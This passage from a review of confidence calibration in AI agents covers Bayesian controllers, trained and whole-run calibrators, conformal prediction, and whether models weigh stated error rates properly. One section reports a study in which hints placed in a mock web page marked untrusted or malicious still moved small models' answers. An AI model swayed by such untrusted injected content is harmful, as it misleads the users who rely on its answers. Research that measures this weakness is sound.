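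Lu and colleagues combine training with the explicit reliability figures that supporters of Bayes' rule ask for. In the toxicity example, a small model would add a note to the classifier's result that a third of such flags are correct. The large model would not have to learn that figure, but it would have to use it properly. Whether models use stated error rates properly in general is a separate question.

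### How well calibrated current search agents are

According to Xuan and colleagues, BrowseComp (2025), a benchmark of hard web-browsing questions, and its Chinese counterpart both found larger calibration errors in agents with tools than in models without them. Hard questions still cause high calibration errors in all the models tested on *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark that requires long searches. The best of them, GPT-5.5, answered only 35% of the questions correctly. Some models left out their confidence, which makes the calibration results less precise.

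Figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, calculates ECE with five confidence bins, as BrowseComp does, while Xuan and colleagues use ten. Differences in difficulty matter even more, because an agent that always states 95% confidence has a far higher ECE on questions it usually gets wrong.

The strongest models differ considerably in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit from September, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same range and became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the relevant evidence. These results rest on little more than 100 answers per model and condition. They show that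 a search agent need not be badly overconfident, but they can't show which kind of training explains the difference.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) criticises the earlier reward-based work because it calibrates confidence in a single output rather than in an agent's eventual success in a long task. This criticism is only partly fair to the search agents above, which take several steps. But those agents finish with a short answer that a program can mark at once, whereas a task that runs for hours gives far fewer outcomes to learn from. Some researchers therefore leave the agent unchanged and fit a separate calibrator to its past runs.

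### When the tool changes after training

The main objection to learned confidence is that it is specific to the tools and questions used in training. An agent that practised with the toxicity classifier will have learned to state 33% after a flag. Suppose the developers replace the classifier with one that clears only 60% of harmless compounds instead of 80%. The correct probability after a flag falls to 20%. With a better classifier that clears 98%, it rises to 83%. All three classifiers flag a compound with the same word, "toxic", so the agent has no reason to change its answer. A controller that uses Bayes' rule would need only the new clearance rate, whereas the trained agent would need retraining or some sign that the tool had changed.

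Xuan and colleagues came close to testing this when they replaced the old copy of Wikipedia with live web search. On the same SimpleQA-verified questions, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter agent without calibration training rose from 35% to 76%. With the old copy, that agent had stated an average confidence of about 96%, so the better tool would have removed most of its calibration error even if its confidence had stayed the same. A lower calibration error after a change of tool therefore does not prove that the agent responded to the change.

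The results for Qwen3-4B give better evidence that a trained agent can adjust its confidence when its search tool changes. An agent's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. With the old Wikipedia, the agent trained on the margin-separated reward had an accuracy of 41.8% and an ECE of 0.106, so its average confidence was at most 52%. With live search, its accuracy was 85.0% and its ECE was no more than 0.14, so its average confidence was at least 71%. Its average confidence therefore rose by at least 18 percentage points without further training.

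This is probably because better search results look better. When a page states the answer plainly, the agent can see that the result is useful, and NOVA's success with a real search component is consistent with this. A classifier that returns one word gives no such clue, and neither does a false web page that reads like a true one. The objection is therefore strongest for errors that the agent can't detect from the output.

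Calibration can also worsen when the questions change, even if the tool stays the same. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the agent trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.06 to 0.10 on the two question sets used in its training, and 0.13 to 0.34 on the other six. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on trivia questions gave more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, while one trained on HotpotQA gave more right than wrong.

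Developers could reduce the problem by varying the tool's error rate during training and telling the agent the current rate each time. The agent would then learn to adjust its confidence to the tool's reliability instead of learning a single value. None of the experiments above does this, and none changes a tool's accuracy after training while keeping the questions and the appearance of its results the same.

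BrowseComp-Plus is a suitable test bed for search. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes it as having 830 questions, a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and human-verified labels for the documents that contain the evidence. The benchmark's standard evaluation also records calibration error. Researchers could replace a known share of the evidence with equally fluent false documents and measure whether an agent's confidence falls as far as its accuracy.

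## The case for calibrating the whole run from its outcomes

When an agent reports that a compound is toxic, a developer can later check the answer against a laboratory result. The steps that led to the answer are harder to judge, because their value often becomes clear only at the end. A search that looks pointless may rule out an incorrect candidate, and a sensible query may lead to a misleading page. Some researchers therefore calibrate confidence for the whole run. They collect past runs, record which ones succeeded, and fit a function that estimates the probability of success from a run's features.

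This approach accounts for errors that nobody has measured separately, as training by reward does. Unlike training, it doesn't change the agent, so it can't reduce the agent's accuracy.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

A simpler method would be to ask the agent for its confidence at every step and multiply the numbers. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, one failure ruins the run, and the steps are independent. The run then succeeds about 90% of the time with 10 steps, 61% with 50 and 37% with 100.

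Those figures depend heavily on independence. The table also shows the two extremes, with every step still succeeding 99% of the time.

| Steps | No run has more than one failure | Independent failures | Steps all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 61% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 99% |

Lin and colleagues give a minimal counterexample to multiplying the confidence at each step to get the confidence for the whole run. Suppose one fair coin decides both steps of a two-step run. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, a confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If only the first step succeeds on heads and only the second succeeds on tails, the calibrated confidences and their product are the same, but the run never succeeds.

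For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If both steps succeed 90% of the time, the product is 81%. A correlation of 0.5 raises the true probability to 85.5%.

For longer runs, Lin and colleagues limit how far the product can be from the truth. Let R be the probability that the whole run succeeds, p_k how often step k succeeds overall, and q_k how often it succeeds when every earlier step has succeeded. Then

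|R − p₁ × … × p_T| ≤ Σ |q_k − p_k|, summed from k = 2 to T

and each gap depends on a correlation:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

Here R_{k−1} is the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρ_k is the correlation between step k succeeding and all earlier steps succeeding. In the two-step example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.05, so the bound is 5 percentage points. The actual error is 4.5 points.

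The last factor grows as unbroken records of success become rare, so even a weak correlation matters in a long run. This growth also makes the bound uninformative for many long runs. With 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, a constant correlation of about 0.13 pushes the bound above 1, which is the most two probabilities can differ.

Multiplying p₁ by q₂, q₃ and so on gives the exact probability that every step succeeds, even if the steps are correlated. However, each q_k assumes that all earlier steps succeeded, and an agent often can't tell whether they did. The formulas also assume that a failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that can repeat a failed search.

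Lin and colleagues measured how errors at different steps are related in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent farther from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors in those steps, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the true share was 27%. The predictions were too low because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

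Overconfidence at each step can matter more than dependence. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, and a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. In one set of mathematics chains, the product of the stated confidences averaged 84%, but only 42% of the chains succeeded. The gap arose because the model was overconfident about each answer and multiplying the confidences compounded the error. Dependence narrowed the gap by about 5 points. A logistic regression that used only summaries of the same four confidences, fitted to the outcomes of other chains, reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.15.

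### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, apply the same idea to full agent runs. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of text it wrote. It summarises each run in 48 numbers:

- 19 describe how these probabilities change, such as the largest drop between steps.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
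- 10 describe how steady the probabilities are over the whole run.
- 5 describe length, such as the number of steps and the amount of text in each.

A logistic regression converts them into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of features, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant. A penalty on large weights discourages the regression from fitting noise. In the reduced version, the penalty sets many weights to zero and keeps between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

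Zhang and colleagues ran an agent that writes Python code to call tools such as web search. They collected 165 to 500 runs on each of eight benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the final answers were correct. Its judgments matched those of human experts 90–95% of the time, so some of the calibrator's training labels were wrong. The table shows the results for the reduced version.

| Benchmark | What it tests | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
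|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Single facts | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | Facts from several documents | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions with hidden steps | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
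| Humanity's Last Exam | Problems hard for experts | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | Long tasks with several tools | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The agent's own stated confidence was much worse calibrated. Its ECE was 0.121 on SimpleQA, 0.454 on GPQA and 0.656 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC reduced the ECE by more than 0.6 but raised AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of that improvement in ECE probably came from lowering the agent's confidence in every answer on a test it usually failed, rather than from recognising which answers were right.

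A fairer comparison is with temperature scaling, which also learns from outcomes but fits only one number. It usually divides the log-odds of every confidence by that number. Applied to the average probability in the agent's last step, it had an ECE of 0.071 on SimpleQA, almost the same as HTC's 0.068. HTC was better at ranking there, with an AUROC of 0.752 compared with 0.698. On Humanity's Last Exam, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.436. Dividing log-odds can pull a confidence of 95% towards 50% but never below it. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct an agent that is usually wrong, whereas HTC's regression can, because its constant b can shift confidences below 50%.

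One SimpleQA question asked how many corners Barcelona took in a 2006 semi-final. The agent answered 0, but the correct number was 3. The probabilities in its last step averaged 75%, while HTC gave the run a confidence of 12%.

The strongest single predictor was most often a feature of the first or last step. Li and colleagues similarly found that an agent's confidence at the last step predicted success better than any summary of all the steps. On the combined runs from seven benchmarks, all 48 features gave an AUROC of 0.843, and the five length features alone gave 0.783. Both figures may be inflated, because run length can indicate whether a question came from an easy benchmark or a hard one. On individual benchmarks, the full set of features never exceeded 0.79.

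### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues also tested confidence before a run ends. At each step, which they call a checkpoint, the agent states the probability that its final answer will be correct. To compute their metric, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), they pair each probability with the outcome of its run, pool the pairs from all runs, and calculate the ECE in the usual way. This requires no labels for individual steps.

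They compared stated confidence with a logistic regression whose only input was the step number, not anything the agent had found. They fitted it to other runs to estimate how often a run that reached a given step went on to succeed.

| Task and model | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
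| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence was worse calibrated than the step number but ranked runs slightly better. Neither difference was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures. Llama's stated confidence there tended to be higher in runs that failed, so ranking runs by it was worse than ranking them at random.

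In a repeat of the HotpotQA test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen. Its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice Qwen's and more than 0.2 higher than the step-number baseline's. However, its confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, which carried almost no information in such short runs (AUROC 0.495).

The baseline learned from outcomes, while the agents had no such training, so its better calibration is unsurprising. It also benefited from pooling checkpoints across steps. It assigns the same probability to every run at a given step, so it can't show which of two runs at step ten is more likely to fail, but it ranks well on ALFWorld because failing runs last longer and supply most of the late checkpoints. Still, an agent's stated confidence should contain more information than the step count, and in these tests it often didn't.

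Pooling can also hide large errors. At the first step on HotpotQA, Qwen's average confidence was 49%, but 66% of the runs succeeded. By the sixth and last possible step, its average confidence was 45%, but only 13% of the remaining runs succeeded. In all four combinations of task and model, the agent was overconfident late in the run. Recalibrating Qwen's confidence on the pooled data reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but increased the overconfidence at step six from 32 to 41 percentage points. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap between confidence and success rate at each step, with its sign.

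Learning from outcomes needs little data if calibration is the only goal. With 25 labelled HotpotQA runs, recalibration improved on the raw stated confidence in about three quarters of resamples, and with 200 runs it almost always did. More labels did not improve the ranking. On ALFWorld, recalibrating Llama's confidence reduced the TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by replacing it with a nearly constant value, which was calibrated but uninformative, like the confidence of the agent that ignored its toxicity classifier.

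### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses past cases, but it produces a set of possible answers instead of a confidence score. If the user chooses an error rate α of 10%, the method builds sets that contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

Suppose a developer has 99 past questions with known answers. For each one, they calculate a score that is higher when the system rates the correct answer as less plausible. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as a cutoff. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. If the new question comes from the same population as the old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the set has a 90% chance of containing that answer. This holds however poor the scores are, but poor scores lead to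 larger sets. For the toxicity question, the set in a doubtful case would contain both "toxic" and "harmless".

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) apply this to retrieved passages in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*. They use past questions to set a search-score cutoff that 90% of the passages from the right source pass. The model then receives only passages that pass the cutoff.

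The paper partly describes the result as a guarantee that a passage above the cutoff comes from the right source. The method supports only the reverse, that a passage from the right source has a 90% chance of passing the cutoff. Similarly, a toxicity classifier's sensitivity is not the probability that a flagged compound is toxic. If most retrieved passages come from the wrong source, most of those that pass may too. The guarantee also doesn't cover the final answer, because the right source can contain a false statement and the model can misread a true one.

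Even a valid guarantee applies only on average over questions. Suppose 90% of users ask about common compounds and 10% about rare ones. Sets that contain the correct answer for 95% of the common compounds and 45% of the rare ones still reach 90% overall. A user who asks about a rare compound therefore can't treat the 90% as the confidence for that question. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of case unless its sets are too large to be useful.

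The calibration questions must also resemble the ones that users ask. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that violations are common and can reduce the sets' coverage below the stated level. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal prediction in training language models, bounds the loss of coverage. If no event differs in probability by more than 20 percentage points between the calibration and test data, 90% coverage can fall to about 70%. The actual loss may be smaller. When the researchers calibrated a model on school-level mathematics and tested it on graduate-level science, coverage stayed well above the bound.

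Geissler and colleagues show how retrieval can break the condition. They measured how often at least one of the ten retrieved passages passed the cutoff, which should be about 90% of the time. On most of their 13 datasets the rate was close to that or higher, but on two sets of financial questions it was only 75.8% and 61.4%. The search often failed to find the right passage for those questions, so the cutoff reflected only the cases in which the search had succeeded. When the researchers removed the passages below the cutoff, the share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged consistent with the retrieved text fell from 60% to 50% on one set and from 65% to 50% on the other. On a set where the search worked well, the same filter raised that share from 53% to 60%.

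The steps of a single run are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Guarantees for individual steps also give only a weak guarantee for the whole run. If each of 50 steps has an error rate of at most 1%, the general guarantee is that the run's error rate is at most 50%. A developer can avoid both problems by treating each finished run as one case and calibrating on its outcome. This works as long as the tasks keep coming from the same population and the agent and its tools stay the same.

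### The reply from those who model each tool

Supporters of explicit error rates object that a score for the whole run doesn't show where the doubt comes from. None of HTC's 48 features identifies a tool or uses the content of its result. HTC therefore gives two runs the same confidence if the agent writes the same text with the same probabilities in both, even if one used a good classifier and the other a nearly worthless one.

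What the agent should do also depends on the source of the doubt. Lin and colleagues point out that the agent should ask the user a question when a request is ambiguous, do a second check when a tool is unreliable, and make a new plan after an early mistake. A confidence of 40% could come from any of these problems. The Bayesian controller can trace its probability to particular reports, at least for the components it models.

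Like a trained agent, a whole-run calibrator can become outdated when a developer replaces a tool. Refitting it requires new runs with known outcomes, and even with 100 runs, the standard error of an 80% success rate is 4 percentage points. To update a controller, the developer only has to run the new tool alone on cases with known answers.

HTC's results show how badly a calibrator can perform on tasks it wasn't trained on. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, a calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for one trained on GPQA. A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 for one trained on that exam. These tests changed the questions but not the tools, so they support the objection only indirectly.

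Training on more varied runs helps calibration. Zhang and colleagues fitted one calibrator to seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA without refitting. Its ECE was better than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 compared with 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 compared with 0.686). The calibrator trained on GAIA had only 165 runs to learn from.

The two approaches can also work together. Lin and colleagues describe a system by Donaldson and colleagues for agents that retrieve documents. It connects signals from the planning, evaluation and answering stages in a Bayesian network, and estimates the probability that the run has failed and the probability that each stage is at fault. In principle, a developer who replaced one component could re-estimate only the part of the network that describes that component.

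## Do language models use an error rate they are told?

The simplest way to give an agent a tool's error rate is to write it in the prompt. The model then has to work out for itself how much to adjust its confidence. Lu and colleagues found that reliability scores in the prompt improved a large model's calibration, but they didn't vary the scores to test whether confidence changed by the right amount. Other researchers have since measured this directly.

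### How far confidence should move

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, work out the correct change for a question with four options. Suppose a predictor names the correct option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option C is correct, the predictor names C with probability r. If another option is correct, it names C with probability (1 − r)/3. The likelihood ratio for C is therefore 3r/(1 − r), and the log-odds of C should change by

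log(3r / (1 − r))

A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its ratio is 1 and the log-odds shouldn't move. At 95% accuracy, the ratio is 57 and the shift is +4.04. At 5% accuracy, the ratio is 0.16 and the shift is −1.85, because a predictor that is usually wrong gives evidence against the option it names. The correct shift doesn't depend on how probable the model thought C was beforehand.

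### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues first tested sources with no stated accuracy. They gave three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They added a sentence to each question, saying that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought a certain option was the answer. They picked that option without regard to whether it was correct. Each model reasoned before answering, and it answered every version of 800 questions 200 or 500 times so that the researchers could measure the probability of each option from how often the model chose it.

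On average, a hint moved the log-odds of the suggested option by about the same amount whether the model had previously chosen it 10% or 90% of the time. Bayes' rule requires this pattern, since each source acts like a fixed likelihood ratio. But the ratios were the wrong size. The dog's hint moved the log-odds by 2.40 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 2.08 in Gemma 4 E2B, and the friend's hint had nearly the same effect. The professor's hint moved them by 3.86 and 3.42. By the formula above, a shift of 2.40 would be right for a predictor that is 79% accurate, and a shift of 3.86 for one that is 94% accurate.

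How readily a model followed a source varied a lot from question to question. In all three models, the questions on which the model readily followed the dog were usually also the ones on which it readily followed the professor, with correlations of about 0.75 or more. A developer who applied one fixed discount to each source would still leave large errors on some questions.

### Telling the model the accuracy

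The researchers then described the source as an independent predictor, stated its accuracy, and explained that its wrong answers were picked at random from the incorrect options. They tested nine accuracies on 200 questions per model. The table shows the average change in log-odds for seven of those accuracies.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
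| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

The correct shift grows by 5.89 as accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, but Qwen's grew by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Both models chose the predictor's option more often even when the prompt described the predictor as always wrong. Qwen chose that option 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, compared with 49% for both without a hint.

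Qwen's shift at 95% accuracy is almost exactly right only by coincidence, because the model also shifted by 2.70 for a predictor that was no better than chance. A developer who tested only accurate tools could easily conclude, mistakenly, that Qwen uses error rates well.

Both models could move away from an option in response to a direct statement against it. When the professor thought the answer was *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But neither model inferred from a low accuracy that the named option had become less likely.

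Warnings reduced the effect of hints but did not eliminate it. Guo and colleagues put the hints in a mock web page and added a sentence telling the model that the excerpt was untrusted and not to rely on it. The effect of the professor's hint fell from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma. The effect of the dog's hint fell from 2.01 to 0.99 in Qwen and from 3.18 to 1.63 in Gemma. When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the hint still moved the log-odds by +0.44 in both models.

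These models are far smaller than those in most serious agents. The researchers chose them because sampling hundreds of answers to every question would cost too much with a large model, and they leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

### Too much weight on disagreement

Somewhat larger models, now also dated, made a related mistake. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told the models the answer of a fictitious second model, the adviser, and its accuracy, from 50% to 100%. With two options and an adviser of accuracy r, the likelihood ratio is r/(1 − r), so a model should abandon its answer only if its confidence was below r.

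Gemma 3 12B changed its answer much too readily when an adviser disagreed. If the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance, the model still switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. For advisers with stated accuracies of 60% and 70%, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. The model did use the stated accuracy, since it switched more often for better advisers, but it treated all of them as much more accurate than stated.

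When the researchers hid the model's first answer, disagreement changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would, while agreement changed it 1.10 times as much. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement. Gemma switched answers after disagreement 85% of the time in these trials, compared with 39% when it could see its first answer. An agent can usually see its earlier conclusions, so the same tool result could affect it differently depending on whether it had already written down an answer.

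Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence, without stating any error rates, and asked for an answer and a confidence. Evidence that supported the right answer raised confidence, as it should. Conflicting evidence had inconsistent effects. On school mathematics problems, it raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93% while accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. On science questions, it lowered GPT-4o's confidence from 92.5% to 87.5%, but accuracy fell by about the same amount, so the model remained 20 percentage points overconfident.

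The models also stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a more authoritative source, but this didn't always improve their calibration. So words that suggest how reliable a source is can shift confidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. This agrees with older results, cited in *BASIL* (2025), that language models departed further from Bayes' rule than people did when updating their beliefs.

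### How much evidence stands behind a belief

An agent also has to distinguish an error rate based on many observations from one based on few, as with the tested and untested search tools. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used coin tosses to measure whether models do this.

They gave a model 64 tosses, either as a list of heads and tails or as a sentence stating how many of each there were. Then they added 16 new tosses and observed how far the model's estimate moved. The weight of the old evidence is

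w = 16 × a / S

where a measures how strongly the final estimate follows the share of heads in the old tosses, and S how strongly it follows the share in the new ones. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w = 64. The old tosses then count for exactly as many observations as they contain.

Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the 64 tosses counted for 20 to 53 observations when listed and 9 to 151 when summarised. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on the wording of the question. When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, Qwen3-32B gave the summary a weight of 128. It gave a weight of 42 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, even though both questions have the same Bayesian answer.

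Reasoning removed most of the error. Three of the models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. The 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. The models still sometimes miscounted a list. When a miscount changed the answer, Qwen3.8-27B used its own wrong count in 179 of 183 cases. An agent that estimates a tool's reliability from a log of past results would therefore do better to get the totals from a program.

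Leading commercial models did better even with little or no reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol gave the list a weight of 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning off for nearly all its answers, gave both forms a weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave both a weight of 66 at its lowest reasoning setting.

### Sources with 95% or 55% accuracy

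Li and colleagues also tested a stated error rate. They gave the model a source's estimate of the probability of heads (75%, for example) instead of tosses, and said that 95% or 55% of the source's past reports had been accurate. Their Bayesian reference treats an inaccurate report as uninformative, so before any tosses the estimate should be 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 74%, for the reliable source and about 64% for the unreliable one.

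New tosses should then change the agent's trust in the source. If only 4 of 16 tosses land heads, the probability that the reliable source is right falls from 95% to about 1%, because that result would be very unlikely if the claim were true. The estimate should then be about 28%, close to what the tosses alone imply.

A model therefore has to discount an unreliable source's claim at the start and drop the claim when the evidence contradicts it. Of six models that answered without reasoning, only Qwen3-32B did both, but it discounted too little. It moved 82% of the way toward the unreliable source's claims, compared with 55% for the reference. Gemma 3 27B fully accepted both sources' claims until it saw tosses, and Llama 3.1 8B neither discounted the claim nor dropped it later.

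Reasoning helped less here than with counts because the models calculated different things. After seeing new tosses, Qwen3-32B updated the probability that the source was right in 46% of its written reasoning, but Qwen3.5-122B did so in 6%. In 47% of cases, Qwen3.5-122B averaged the claim with the estimate from the tosses, weighting the claim by the source's stated accuracy. In the example, that method would give 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 28%, or about 73%, because the claim keeps its 0.95 weight even after the tosses have contradicted it. Depending on the model, 26% to 54% of the written reasoning used only the new tosses.

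The prompt may be partly responsible. It gave the share of reports that were accurate but not what an inaccurate report would look like, so each model had to make its own assumption. A classifier's sensitivity and specificity are less ambiguous because they give how often it is right on positive cases and on negative cases.

### Frontier models that reason

The best evidence that strong models can use a stated error rate comes from a statistics problem. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026), a model estimates a hidden average from a few noisy numbers. The prompt also includes a sentence describing roughly where the average lies. In the version where this sentence can be wrong, the prompt gives the chance of that, 10%, and the range from which the average was drawn if it is wrong.

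Nguyen and colleagues measure the sentence's value by how many extra numbers a model would need to predict equally well without it. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, a precise and fully reliable sentence is worth 34.6 numbers. A 10% error rate cuts this to 5.0. Nearly all the remaining value comes from checking the sentence against the numbers, since a predictor that kept its trust at 90% whatever the numbers showed would gain only 0.3.

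With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal value of 5.0, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached about two thirds of it. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 reached only about 1. The prompt gave them the same error rate both times, so they fell short without reasoning because they didn't do the calculation.

A further test showed that strong models use the stated figures. The researchers kept the same accurate sentences but described them as less precise than they were. The ideal value fell from 34.6 to 13.7, and the values for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and the open model Gemma 4 31B, all with reasoning, fell to between 11 and 14. If the models had relied only on how well the sentences fitted the numbers, the new description would have made no difference.

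These results don't contradict the study with the dog. The small models in that study also reasoned before answering, but the tasks differed in how obviously they called for a calculation. Nguyen and colleagues posed a problem explicitly about combining the stated figures, and they tested only one error rate. Guo and colleagues asked exam questions and mentioned the predictor in passing, which is closer to what happens when an agent reads a tool's output in the middle of a task. Repeating the exam-question test with predictors of 5% and 25% accuracy on GPT-6 Sol or a similar model would show whether strong models make the small models' mistake when nothing prompts them to calculate.

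### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

A medical test's result, like the toxicity classifier's, has to be combined with a base rate, which people often leave out. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), when physicians are asked how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease, they often give the test's sensitivity, or the difference between its sensitivity and specificity.

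Language models can make the same kind of error. *DIAG* (2026), which describes a way to train models on problems that target their mistakes, gives an example. Machine A makes 60% of the items, and 5% of its output is defective. Machine B makes the other 40%, and 3% of its output is defective. A student model put the probability that a defective item came from A at 5/8 instead of the correct 5/7, which ignores the machines' shares of production. The model then checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, but this check could not reveal the error because any two shares of a whole add up to 1.

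The mistake was small here, but if A made only 1% of the items, the same shortcut would still give 62.5%, while the correct answer would be 1.7%.

Only one student model made this error, and stronger models can avoid it, as Filbry and colleagues found with their protein problems. But those problems explicitly asked for the posterior, whereas an agent given the word "toxic" by a classifier must first recognise that it needs to work one out.

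### Where to do the arithmetic

These experiments are evidence against implementing the Bayesian approach by putting an error rate in a prompt and accepting the confidence the model then states, but not against using a separate controller that puts the error rate directly into the formula. A controller would leave the log-odds unchanged after a report from a predictor that was guessing and lower them after one from a predictor that was usually wrong, regardless of whose name was on the report.

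Two recent medical systems work this way. *BayesPath* (2026), an agent that examines tissue images, answers from an explicit belief that it updates with every observation. The paper cites evidence that language models stop updating too early when they receive observations one at a time. In *MoBayes* (2026), a language model talks to the patient and turns the replies into evidence, and a separate Bayesian engine calculates the diagnosis.

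A controller can leave a language model's errors uncorrected. In a test of MoBayes on 50 simulated cases, most of the system's high-confidence wrong diagnoses began with incorrect evidence from its language-model components, most often a symptom or other finding that the patient didn't have. When the evidence was accurate, the engine reliably reached the right diagnosis. A controller's error rates therefore have to include the model's misreadings, as in the toxicity example.

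Guo and colleagues trained a small network on artificial questions with hints from two sources, one of which carried no information. The network learned to ignore the uninformative source. When they then rewarded it equally for following either source, it began to follow both. Training that rewards a model for agreeing with users could have a similar effect, although the experiment doesn't establish that this is why the real models trusted the dog.

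Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks on problems in which 90% of the descriptions applied to the task at hand. When every description in the test applied, the networks still gave them a weight of about 0.88 and got only 60% of the possible benefit, a weakness that critics of learned confidence would expect. The input contained no reliability figure, so the networks could not detect the change.

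A stated error rate would supply that missing information, but neither experiment trained a model to use one.

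## Do language models weigh real sources by their reliability?

Web pages rarely come with error rates. If two pages give conflicting information about a compound, an agent has to decide which one to believe based on its model's knowledge of each site or the site's past record. Several benchmarks test how well language models do this, and some of their results conflict because the benchmarks define reliability differently.

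### Learn2Discern

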